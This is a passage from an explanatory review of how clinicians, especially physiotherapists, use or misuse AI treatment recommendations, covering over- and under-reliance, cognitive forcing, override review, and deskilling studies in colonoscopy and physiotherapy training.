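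An explanation is more useful if it contains something the clinician can check. If the system recommends manual therapy because a patient "completed all her exercise sessions without benefit", her physiotherapist can ask her whether she did. A paragraph about the general merits of manual therapy would be just as true if the recommendation were wrong for her.

### Rejecting right advice

Clinicians may lose more by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice. In the dermatology study, physicians who had a wrong answer were shown the right one 171 times and failed to adopt it 61 times. They gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one only 17 times. They responded correctly at almost the same rate in both situations, about 64 per cent, but the model was right far more often than it was wrong, so they had many more chances to reject good advice.

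Physicians in the sepsis simulation showed a similar imbalance, stopping about 44 safe recommendations and letting through about 13 unsafe ones. Stopping a safe dose isn't always a mistake, since the physician may have had a better one in mind, and letting through an unsafe dose can do far more harm. When neither option is dangerous, as with the woman's next treatment, the two errors should count about equally.

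Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, compared how much doctors trust an AI and a familiar test. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary infection, then showed some the result of a urine dipstick and others a prediction from an AI tool. The physicians knew that the two were equally accurate. Yet those who saw the AI's prediction changed their estimates 41 per cent less than those who saw the dipstick result, and about a third of them practically ignored it. The physicians who ignored it tended to work in clinics that used less technology, and they mentioned scepticism and the tool's lack of transparency. Otherwise they resembled their colleagues, including in how they prescribed.

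The physicians who used the AI mostly undervalued its negative results. The AI and the dipstick each catch 80 per cent of infections and correctly clear 60 per cent of people without one. For a patient with a 50 per cent chance of infection, a positive result should raise the chance to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67 per cent. A negative result should lower it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25 per cent, a bigger change. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. As a result, they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

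Some physicians also counted the same evidence twice. They had learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, but when they saw both results, they still treated the dipstick as new evidence. A physiotherapist could easily make the same mistake. If the system recommends manual therapy partly because of the woman's questionnaire, her physiotherapist might then read the questionnaire and take it as further support for the recommendation, even though the system has already used it.

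Doctors can also fail to use good advice that they have in front of them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians scored a median of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In a later trial on managing patients, which *AI Consilium* also describes, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. Models have improved a lot since then, so ignoring them now probably does more harm.

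Under-reliance can begin before a clinician has read the advice, as it did for the Norwegian physiotherapists who used SupportPrim mainly to confirm their own plans. Nobody would record that as an error. In everyday care, a clinic can't count how often clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice, but it can record the physiotherapist's plan before and after each recommendation. If 200 recommendations never change a plan, the system isn't helping patients, however good its advice is. If the plan changes whenever the recommendation differs from it, somebody should review a sample of those cases and ask what the physiotherapist checked before changing it.

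## How can a recommendation prompt reflection?

The woman's physiotherapist planned to continue with exercise after session 8, but the system recommends manual therapy. The disagreement is an opportunity for reflective practice, which several research groups have designed software to encourage. The evidence that such software helps is still fairly limited.

### Reflection during and after treatment

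The philosopher Donald Schön popularised the idea in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He used the term reflection-in-action for when professionals notice something surprising in the middle of a task and adjust to it. If the woman winces as she bends, her physiotherapist might try the same movement with her lying down. Reflection-on-action happens afterwards, when the physiotherapist asks why they made a decision and what they would do differently.

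Physiotherapists reflect on past decisions mostly in case reviews with colleagues and in clinical supervision, where they discuss their work with someone more experienced. The registry entry for University College London's *PRISM*, a trial of feedback for physiotherapists, describes supervision as a space to reflect on performance and learn from it.

Physiotherapists can miss things in both kinds of reflection. Reflection during treatment usually starts with a surprise, so an exercise load that is slightly too low for weeks can go unnoticed. In supervision, physiotherapists choose which cases to bring and may remember them differently once they know the outcome. A recommendation that differs from the physiotherapist's plan provides a surprise, and a record made at the time preserves what they were thinking.

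### Writing the plan first

In the simplest design, the physiotherapist writes down a plan before seeing the recommendation, so that the recommendation can't shape it. A useful entry might be "Continue exercise with a lighter load, because she reports pain of 6 while exercising. Expect pain of 5 or less by session 12." The physiotherapist can later check whether the expected result occurred.

It seems reasonable to hope that people who have committed to an answer will defend it against wrong advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with 48 physicians and final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, and half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers told everyone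 that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but lowered its accuracy from 90 per cent for the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent.

Recording an answer before seeing the advice didn't help. Accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In that last block, participants who answered first did worse than those who saw the advice first (52 per cent compared with 65). The answers they recorded before seeing the advice were about as good as ever, so they were abandoning right answers. They also lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The last block also paired each sound with the wrong picture, which may itself have confused people.

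Deciding first can also lead clinicians to reject good advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 emergency clinicians whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when most clinicians had already chosen an answer. They corrected a wrong answer in 15 of the 66 decisions where a right recommendation contradicted it, and abandoned a right answer in 2 of the 31 where a wrong recommendation contradicted it.

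Overall, the odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with a case summary and a recommendation as with no support, while the summary alone made no clear difference. But 15 corrections are too few to explain the whole improvement, so chance may have played a part. One physician said a conflicting recommendation was useful "even if AI is 'wrong'", because it made them stop and think, but a surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting".

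A written first plan is still useful as a record, but the heart-sound results suggest that a physiotherapist who changes the plan should also write down the new fact or argument that justified the change.

### Cognitive forcing

Writing the plan first is an example of cognitive forcing, which adds a step at the moment of decision to make people think more carefully. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

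Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the table combines them.

| Result | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
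| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. When the AI got a meal wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale).

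The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort. If that holds for clinicians, a forced pause will help least with therapists who don't enjoy it, and they need the pause most. The participants were also members of the public choosing food. The heart-sound experiment, which used the answer-first design with medically trained people, found no benefit.

### Questions that argue against the plan

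A pause gives the physiotherapist time to think but doesn't suggest what to think about. Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, propose a second system that questions the clinician's decision. They developed the idea for chronic low back pain, where a Dutch tool already predicts whether a patient will benefit from surgery, a combined physical and psychological programme, or neither.

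In one reported case, a 40-year-old man had had back pain for more than a year. The pain spread to both legs after he walked 500 metres and eased with rest, and he tended to lean forward. The tool estimated that he had a 28 per cent chance of benefiting from surgery, and the surgeon sent him to the combined programme. His pain persisted, and a physiotherapist there suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that can squeeze the nerves. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery he had no symptoms.

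A reflection machine would try to raise that suspicion earlier. It would look for three things:

- the weakest evidence for the decision the clinician has made
- the strongest evidence for an alternative
- a missing test or fact that could have changed the recommendation

For this man, the question might have been, "His leg pain starts with walking and eases with rest. What explains that?" The surgeon would still have had to think of stenosis, but the question would have included the right symptoms.

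The case may make the idea look better than it is, because we know how it ended. The same question would come up for many patients who don't have stenosis, and someone would have to answer it each time. Haselager and colleagues proposed the idea but did not test whether it improves decisions. They also warn that a complicated reflection machine could become another black box.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared ways to present AI advice. Questions written by an AI seemed to make the task feel more manageable. They also exposed flaws in the AI's reasoning, which could lower trust in it. Lower trust is good if the advice is poor, but people could come to rely on the AI too little if the questions make good advice look doubtful too.

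### Evidence for and against each option

A system could also leave out the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends who give advice. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the clinician decides which of the rest to explore.

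Miller's argument rests partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. Trainees who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

One way to measure evidence is to ask how much more common a fact is when an idea is true than when it is false. For a fact x and a hypothesis h, the weight of evidence is

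w = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose the hypothesis is that a patient will improve with exercise, and she sleeps well but fears movement. If 60 per cent of similar patients who improved with exercise slept well, compared with 30 per cent of those who didn't improve, then good sleep has a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.3) = +0.69. If fear of movement was half as common among those who improved, its weight is −0.69, and the two facts cancel out. The physiotherapist can see this balance and decide that one of the facts matters less for this patient. The weights only help predict whether she will improve with exercise, so they don't show which treatment would help her more.

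Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong for half of the houses. When it was wrong, people who saw its prediction and the evidence for it gave the model's answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for people who saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. However, when the model was right, the second group gave a different answer more often (24 per cent of the time compared with 18). Both groups took about 18 minutes.

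Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right in 80 of 100 cases and people behaved the same way, they would agree with about 4 fewer wrong predictions but reject about 5 more right ones. The two effects balance when the model is right about 76 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people might well trust a better model more, but evaluative AI seems most useful where recommendations are often wrong.

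The approach also doesn't protect against misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Miller accepts that the approach takes more mental effort and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions where there is time to explore. These would include changing the woman's treatment at session 8, but not adding two repetitions to an exercise.

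### Comparing a therapist with colleagues

A habit can be hard to spot when a clinician looks at one patient at a time. PRISM compares a first contact physiotherapist's pattern of decisions with that of colleagues. These physiotherapists see patients in British general practices without a doctor screening them first. A dashboard might show a physiotherapist that they are "in the top 20% of MRI requesters". Only the physiotherapist and their supervisor see the dashboard, and they can discuss it in supervision.

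University College London is running PRISM as a feasibility trial to find out whether a full trial would work. It began in April 2026 and compares services that have the dashboard with services that don't, with a planned 60 participants. There are no results yet.

Some physiotherapists will always be in the top 20 per cent for scan requests, even if they all request the right number. A physiotherapist with older or sicker patients may also have good reason to request more. A learned system could make the comparison fairer by estimating, for each patient, how likely colleagues would be to request a scan. If these probabilities add up to 6 for a physiotherapist who requested 12, the gap is worth discussing. Colleagues can share a bad habit, though, so the discussion should also refer to guidelines.

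### What an override can mean

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes five possible reasons for a clinician to override a system's recommendation. The clinician may know something the system doesn't, interpret the same facts differently, face a practical obstacle, follow a local rule, or lack the skill or confidence to do what the system recommends. An override therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the clinician or the system was wrong. The paper comes from Altitude, a company whose system supports care for long-term conditions such as heart failure.

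Retraining a system on overrides without separating these reasons can make it worse. Suppose a recommendation is right but difficult, and 35 of 50 clinicians override it because they have never given that treatment. A system that counts votes will stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in that area:

weight = β₀ + β₁ × skill

Skill runs from 0 to 1. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, a clinician with a skill of 0.2 has a vote worth 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.3, and one with a skill of 0.9 has a vote worth 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.0. If the 35 clinicians have a skill of 0.2, their votes total 35 × 0.3 = 10.5. If the other 15 have a skill of 0.9, their votes total 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the recommendation stands because 15 is greater than 10.5.

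Skill is hard to measure. The proposed system estimates it partly from how well its own model predicts a clinician's choices, so a clinician who keeps overriding a bad recommendation could look unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise that this is circular and want to check the model against patients' outcomes, though they accept that outcomes need careful adjustment for differences between patients. They also warn that once the system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so a mistaken decision to drop it may never come to light. Because they have yet to publish a test of the framework, a physiotherapy clinic would be wise to have people review overrides before any system learns from them.

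The record should include the physiotherapist's first plan, the recommendation, the final treatment, the reason for choosing it and the later outcome. It should also distinguish a changed recommendation from a rejected one, as *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) recommends for studies of cancer treatment. If the system suggests three sessions a week and the physiotherapist chooses two, the record shows the size and direction of the difference.

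### One therapist's month

Suppose a physiotherapist called Anna gets 40 recommendations in a month, each for a different patient. She accepts 30 and overrides 10. Three months later, 18 of the 30 patients whose recommendations she accepted (60 per cent) have clearly improved, compared with 5 of the other 10 (50 per cent). Should she have overridden the recommendations less often?

Anna can't tell from these figures whether accepting or overriding works better. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 41 points in favour of accepting to 22 points in favour of overriding. Even if the true difference were 10 points, she would need about 260 overrides and 780 acceptances to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which would take more than two years. Confounding by indication is also likely, since she probably overrides the system more often for complicated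 patients.

Her reasons are more useful than the outcomes.

| Reason | Overrides | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system lacked a fact | 4 | Three patients hadn't done their home exercises | Add a question about home exercise |
| Practical obstacle | 2 | No appointments for three sessions a week | Raise it with the clinic manager |
| Local rule | 1 | The surgeon had ruled out lifting for six weeks | Add the rule to the system |
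| Clinical disagreement | 2 | The load seemed too high for a very painful back | Discuss it with her supervisor |
| Lack of confidence | 1 | She had never taught heavy lifting to someone with brittle bones | Arrange training |

Anna and her supervisor also notice that she chose a lighter load or fewer sessions in 7 of the 10 cases. The system may be recommending too much, her patients may be frailer than average, or she may be cautious out of habit. If her colleagues make the same change for similar patients, the clinic should examine the system first, but if only Anna does, it should look more closely at her habits.

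Ten cases can also show whether she is overconfident. Suppose she wrote that she was 90 per cent sure each of the ten patients would improve on her own plan. If that confidence was justified, and the patients' results were independent, five or fewer would improve only about once in 600 such months. Such a result would be strong evidence that she was overconfident, but it would not show whether the system's plan would have worked better.

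The clinician's supervisor should read each case before learning the outcome, because a bad result can make a sensible decision look careless. The two should also discuss five accepted recommendations, chosen at random. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without really evaluating them, and reviewing only overrides would not reveal this pattern. At three minutes a case, the 15 cases would take 45 minutes.

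### Time, friction and fear of discipline

Writing down 40 plans at a minute each would take Anna another 40 minutes a month. She can probably spare that, but a Sword Health therapist with 270 sessions a week would need four and a half hours each week. Services like Sword Health could ask for a written plan only when someone proposes a real change of treatment.

Clinicians may also dislike the extra steps. Mastrianni and colleagues cite ophthalmologists who objected when a system asked them to justify certain decisions. In the experiment with meals, people tended to prefer and trust the designs they did worst with when the AI was wrong. A clinic that chooses software by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the version that prompts the least thought. Still, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can reduce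 performance, so an annoying step isn't necessarily useful.

Reflection can also turn into form-filling. *Synthesised core guidance* advises physiotherapists to document their reasoning when they accept or reject an AI recommendation. That is sensible for important decisions, but a physiotherapist who has to do it 40 times a month will soon start pasting in a stock phrase. Singh and colleagues consider even ten seconds of structured input too much in a busy service and suggest one or two clicks. A click is enough to sort overrides by reason, but it prompts little reflection. It seems better to collect clicks for every override and require written reasons only for the few cases that will be discussed in supervision.

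The most serious objection is that managers could use the records against staff. Some of the emergency clinicians worried about legal consequences if they ignored a recommendation. Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have skill gaps. They intend it for staff development, but managers could easily use it for discipline. Physiotherapists who expected that would have good reason to accept doubtful recommendations, or to click "practical obstacle" when they lacked confidence. The clinic would then lose the honest answers the review needs. The clinic should keep override counts out of performance ratings, limit who can see individual records, as PRISM does, and tell staff in advance which events, such as serious harm to a patient, will lead to a separate investigation.

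## Do clinicians lose skills, and do trainees fail to gain them?

Anna's supervisor can learn from her override records how she decides with the system on, but not how well she would plan treatment without it. Someone would have to watch her work with the system off to find that out. Her own planning skills matter even if the system never breaks down, because she uses them to judge its recommendations. Most research on how software affects clinicians' skills has studied doctors who perform colonoscopies with software that spots growths but doesn't recommend treatment.

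### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the live video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

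*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before installation with unaided ones from the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI on other days. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, so that the doctors could get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

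| | Before AI | After AI arrived, system off | After AI arrived, system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole drop, the doctors found no adenoma in about one patient in 17 in whom they would have found one a few months earlier. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before.

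The last column shows that even with the system on, the doctors found adenomas in a slightly smaller share of patients than before its introduction, though chance could explain that gap. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this affects how we should read earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. If AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that compares their work with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit.

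### Other explanations for the fall

The biggest problem with the study is that the number of examinations rose at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

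The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and slightly more of them were men, which should raise it. To adjust for age, the researchers only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

A busier clinic or healthier patients would lower detection on days with AI and days without it, and detection was lower on both kinds of day. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if the system only partly made up for the doctors' lost vigilance. Comparison data from a few Polish centres that had no AI during the same months would have helped separate these explanations, because the suspension of screening would have affected those centres too.

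Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency for an ordinary result to follow an unusually good one. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, fell the most, by about 12 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, but there is no sign that the doctors overlooked more of them.

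In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, similarly warned against blaming AI alone. The study's researchers mostly agree. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, they described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Studies that found no loss

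A Norwegian trial has since tested the same idea with a different design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

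| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rates barely changed. The seven inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI but showed no clear lasting gain. With each doctor counted equally, their average detection rate was 31.8 per cent before AI and 30.1 per cent after it. The study's model, which allows for differences between doctors, also showed no clear change. The pooled rate of 36.3 per cent in the last phase would suggest that they kept over half of the gain, but three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in that phase. The figure therefore comes mostly from the other four, who tended to find more polyps from the start.

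Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why the Norwegian doctors kept their skills when the Polish ones apparently didn't. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary and disappear once doctors know they won't have AI to help. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on AI. It didn't improve their detection while it was on, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

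The trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some harm.

A Japanese study is consistent with the Norwegian one. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the hospital introduced AI got better at unaided examinations, and those who had found few stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the study had no group that never used AI.

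The Japanese data also started a dispute over whether the adenoma detection rate is the right measure. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the system distracts them with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it. It argues that cancers averaging 2 centimetres across are hard to overlook either way, so the patients in the two groups probably differed. This explanation seems more likely, but it means the patients were imperfectly matched, which also weakens the study's reassuring finding about skills.

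Two reviews from autumn 2026 indicate how thin the evidence is. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the studies as inconsistent.

### From spotting growths to choosing treatment

The Polish result may not carry over to choosing a treatment, because spotting a growth on a screen is a perceptual skill. An endoscopist has to stay alert for several minutes while the picture moves, and can miss a growth in a lapse of a second or two. The system can mark the growth the moment it appears. The physiotherapist treating the woman with back pain has time to review her notes and ask another question before choosing between exercise and manual therapy. She also sees a recommendation only occasionally, whereas the colonoscopy software runs throughout the inspection.

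A loss of judgement about treatment would be harder to notice than a loss of skill at detection. A centre can track its endoscopists' detection rates from year to year, but a physiotherapist whose choices got slightly worse would still see most of her patients improve.

The physiotherapy skill most comparable to colonoscopy is probably watching how a patient moves. A therapist who has software to score every squat may stop looking at the knees. Some physiotherapists already worry about this. In the Swedish focus groups reported in *It's a black box*, one said of movement technology, "It's important not to lose your own judgement", and another had found that most such tools overestimate how well the patient functions. These are impressions, but if the tools do overestimate function, therapists have good reason to stay able to judge movement themselves.

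### Four ways to lose a skill

"Deskilling" covers several processes, and they need different remedies.

Less practice is a poor explanation for the Polish study's result, though it is the most obvious cause of deskilling. Among the examinations in the study, each endoscopist did about 42 unaided colonoscopies in the first three months and 34 in the next three, which is hardly a break from practice for someone who has done thousands. Lack of practice is a more serious worry where the system is on for every patient, as a treatment recommender usually would be, because unaided practice then stops.

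Reduced attention explains the Polish result better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which people searching mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, Israeli gastroenterologists, concluded from the eye-movement experiment that doctors with AI look for the system's marks rather than for polyps. If that habit carries over to days without AI, doctors still have the skill but aren't using it. They may then not need more practice, and making it very obvious when the system is off might be enough.

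Clinicians can also lose skills because they get fewer corrections. People learn a lot from committing to an answer that turns out to be wrong. If Anna reads the recommended load before she has thought about it, she never learns that she would have chosen one that was too heavy. If she writes down her plan first, she can at least compare it with the recommendation.

Germenis (2026) describes the last process in *Ontological deskilling*, arguing that a clinician can keep every skill and still become less competent because the categories they learned no longer match the work. The paper is about precision medicine, which regroups patients by molecular tests, risk scores and patterns that algorithms find. The new groups often cut across familiar diagnoses. A doctor who is excellent at recognising a disease may be unable to explain why two patients who both have it now need different treatment.

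Physiotherapy has a mild version of this problem. The version of SupportPrim for Norwegian GPs groups patients by features that affect recovery rather than by which joint hurts. A therapist trained to think in terms of backs and shoulders could find these groups puzzling. Germenis points out that the usual test for deskilling, turning the system off, would miss this. A better test would ask the clinician to explain why the system put two patients with the same diagnosis into different groups.

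Germenis's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. He also uses the word more broadly than usual. Medicine has always revised its categories, and most people would say the remedy is further training. He anticipates this objection and replies that the changes are now so frequent that they are a permanent part of clinical work. That may be true of cancer genetics but isn't obviously true of back pain.

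Some skill losses may not matter. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more making sure the camera has seen every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this with calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is missing or wrong.

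Losing a skill to automation is much more worrying for treatment recommendations than for tasks that nobody has to check, because noticing a wrong recommendation takes roughly the skill that the system has taken over. Few people mind, for example, that accountants have become slower at long division.

### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, define never-skilling as the failure to develop essential skills, and consider it more worrying than deskilling. An experienced physiotherapist who gets rusty has skills to recover, but a student may never have learned them. Clinicians who are still learning need to see and work through common problems many times, and a system that supplies the answer can take away much of that practice. El Tarhouny and Farghaly also say that relying on external support weakens activity in particular parts of the brain,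 but this is best treated as speculation because it rests largely on a single paper about habits in diagnosis.

Students can also learn the system's errors as if they were good practice, which is called mis-skilling. If a system regularly recommends loads that are too light for people with brittle bones, a student who trains with it may keep prescribing them for years after leaving the clinic that used it.

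Mis-skilling is harder to detect because a mis-skilled student can look competent. A hypothetical exam has 20 cases, each with five possible treatments. A panel of experts has agreed on the best treatment for each case, and the system's choice matches theirs in 15.

| Student | Right answers | Same wrong answer as the system, in the 5 cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has no skill and guesses | About 4 of 20 | About 1 of 5 |
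| Has learned the system's habits | 15 of 20 | 5 of 5 |

The second student gets 75 per cent, a comfortable pass in most places. An examiner would find the problem only by comparing the student's wrong answers with the system's. If the examiner had used the system to write the answer key, the student would get full marks.

### A trial with physiotherapy students

The most relevant trial in physiotherapy tested learning with a chatbot rather than with a treatment recommender. *Effects of artificial intelligence based physiotherapy educational approach in developing clinical reasoning* (Ergezen Sahin, Aras Bayram and colleagues, 2025) randomised 40 second-year students in Turkey and Spain to two versions of an eight-hour course on chronic low back pain. Both arms had the same lecture and demonstration of manual techniques. Small groups in one arm then spent a week using ChatGPT to invent a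 patient, question it about assessment and write a treatment plan, which an instructor reviewed. The other arm worked on a written case with textbook chapters and an instructor-led discussion.

The students took the same 20-question multiple-choice test three times, with a maximum score of 100.

| Test | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 57.6 | 46.8 | 10.8 |
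| After the shared lecture | 64.2 | 60.6 | 3.6 |
| At the end, two weeks later | 81.8 | 69.4 | 12.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a greater improvement with ChatGPT and a very large effect size of 3.14. That effect size measures how much the ChatGPT group improved between its second and third tests. It doesn't compare the two groups, so it doesn't measure the benefit of ChatGPT.

The size of the benefit depends on the starting point. Over the whole course, the ChatGPT group gained 24.2 points and the other group 22.6, a difference of about a third of one question. From the second test onward, the ChatGPT group gained 17.6 points and the other group 8.8, a difference of nearly two questions. The second comparison is fairer in one respect, because both groups had been taught identically until then. But the group without ChatGPT had just improved sharply from a low start and may have had less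 left to gain quickly. The reported difference in how the groups changed over time wasn't significant (p = 0.088).

The groups were unequal at the start, which makes any comparison of their final scores unreliable. Randomisation should rarely produce a gap of almost 11 points before teaching begins, and the groups also differed widely in how confident they felt about using AI. With only 20 students in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

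The trial also included a practical exam, which is closer to the skills a clinic needs. An examiner who didn't know which group each student was in rated seven aspects of their work, such as history-taking, examination and clinical judgement. The ChatGPT group averaged 38.0 and the other group 31.3. From the published figures, the true difference could be anything from about 5 points worse to 18 points better with ChatGPT. The students took no practical exam at the start, so the ChatGPT group may have scored higher just because it knew more to begin with.

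Ergezen Sahin and colleagues don't report whether students could use ChatGPT during the knowledge test. If they could, the scores may partly measure ChatGPT's performance. The final test came at the end of the course, so it can't show how much the students retained months later. The trial gives some reassurance that a supervised week with a chatbot doesn't stop students from learning, but it is far too short to reveal never-skilling.

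### PhysIt, an older diagnosis trainer

Physiotherapy teachers had software of this kind before chatbots. *PhysIt* (Mirsky, Hibah and colleagues, 2020) was designed to help students diagnose nerve and muscle problems in the upper body. It uses connections between nerve roots, nerves, muscles and areas of skin that experts entered, rather than learning them from data. From these it works out which faults could explain a patient's symptoms, then suggests the examination that should narrow the list fastest. In simulated cases, the first suggested test removed 47 per cent of the possible explanations, compared with 38 per cent for a test picked at random.

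Thirty-one third-year students tried it on simulated patients. Ten had only anatomical maps, ten could also explore how the parts were connected, and eleven had the full tool, including the suggested tests. Students with the fuller versions were more likely to feel that the tool had improved their choice of tests, but their diagnoses did not improve significantly.

Students' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool helps them. The experiment also wasn't designed to teach them anything, since nobody told the students whether their diagnoses were right or tested them later without the tool.

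### Can a system teach?

The best evidence that trainees can learn from AI comes from a study in Krakow. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. It covered the first 1,000 examinations each endoscopist did after training, all without AI.

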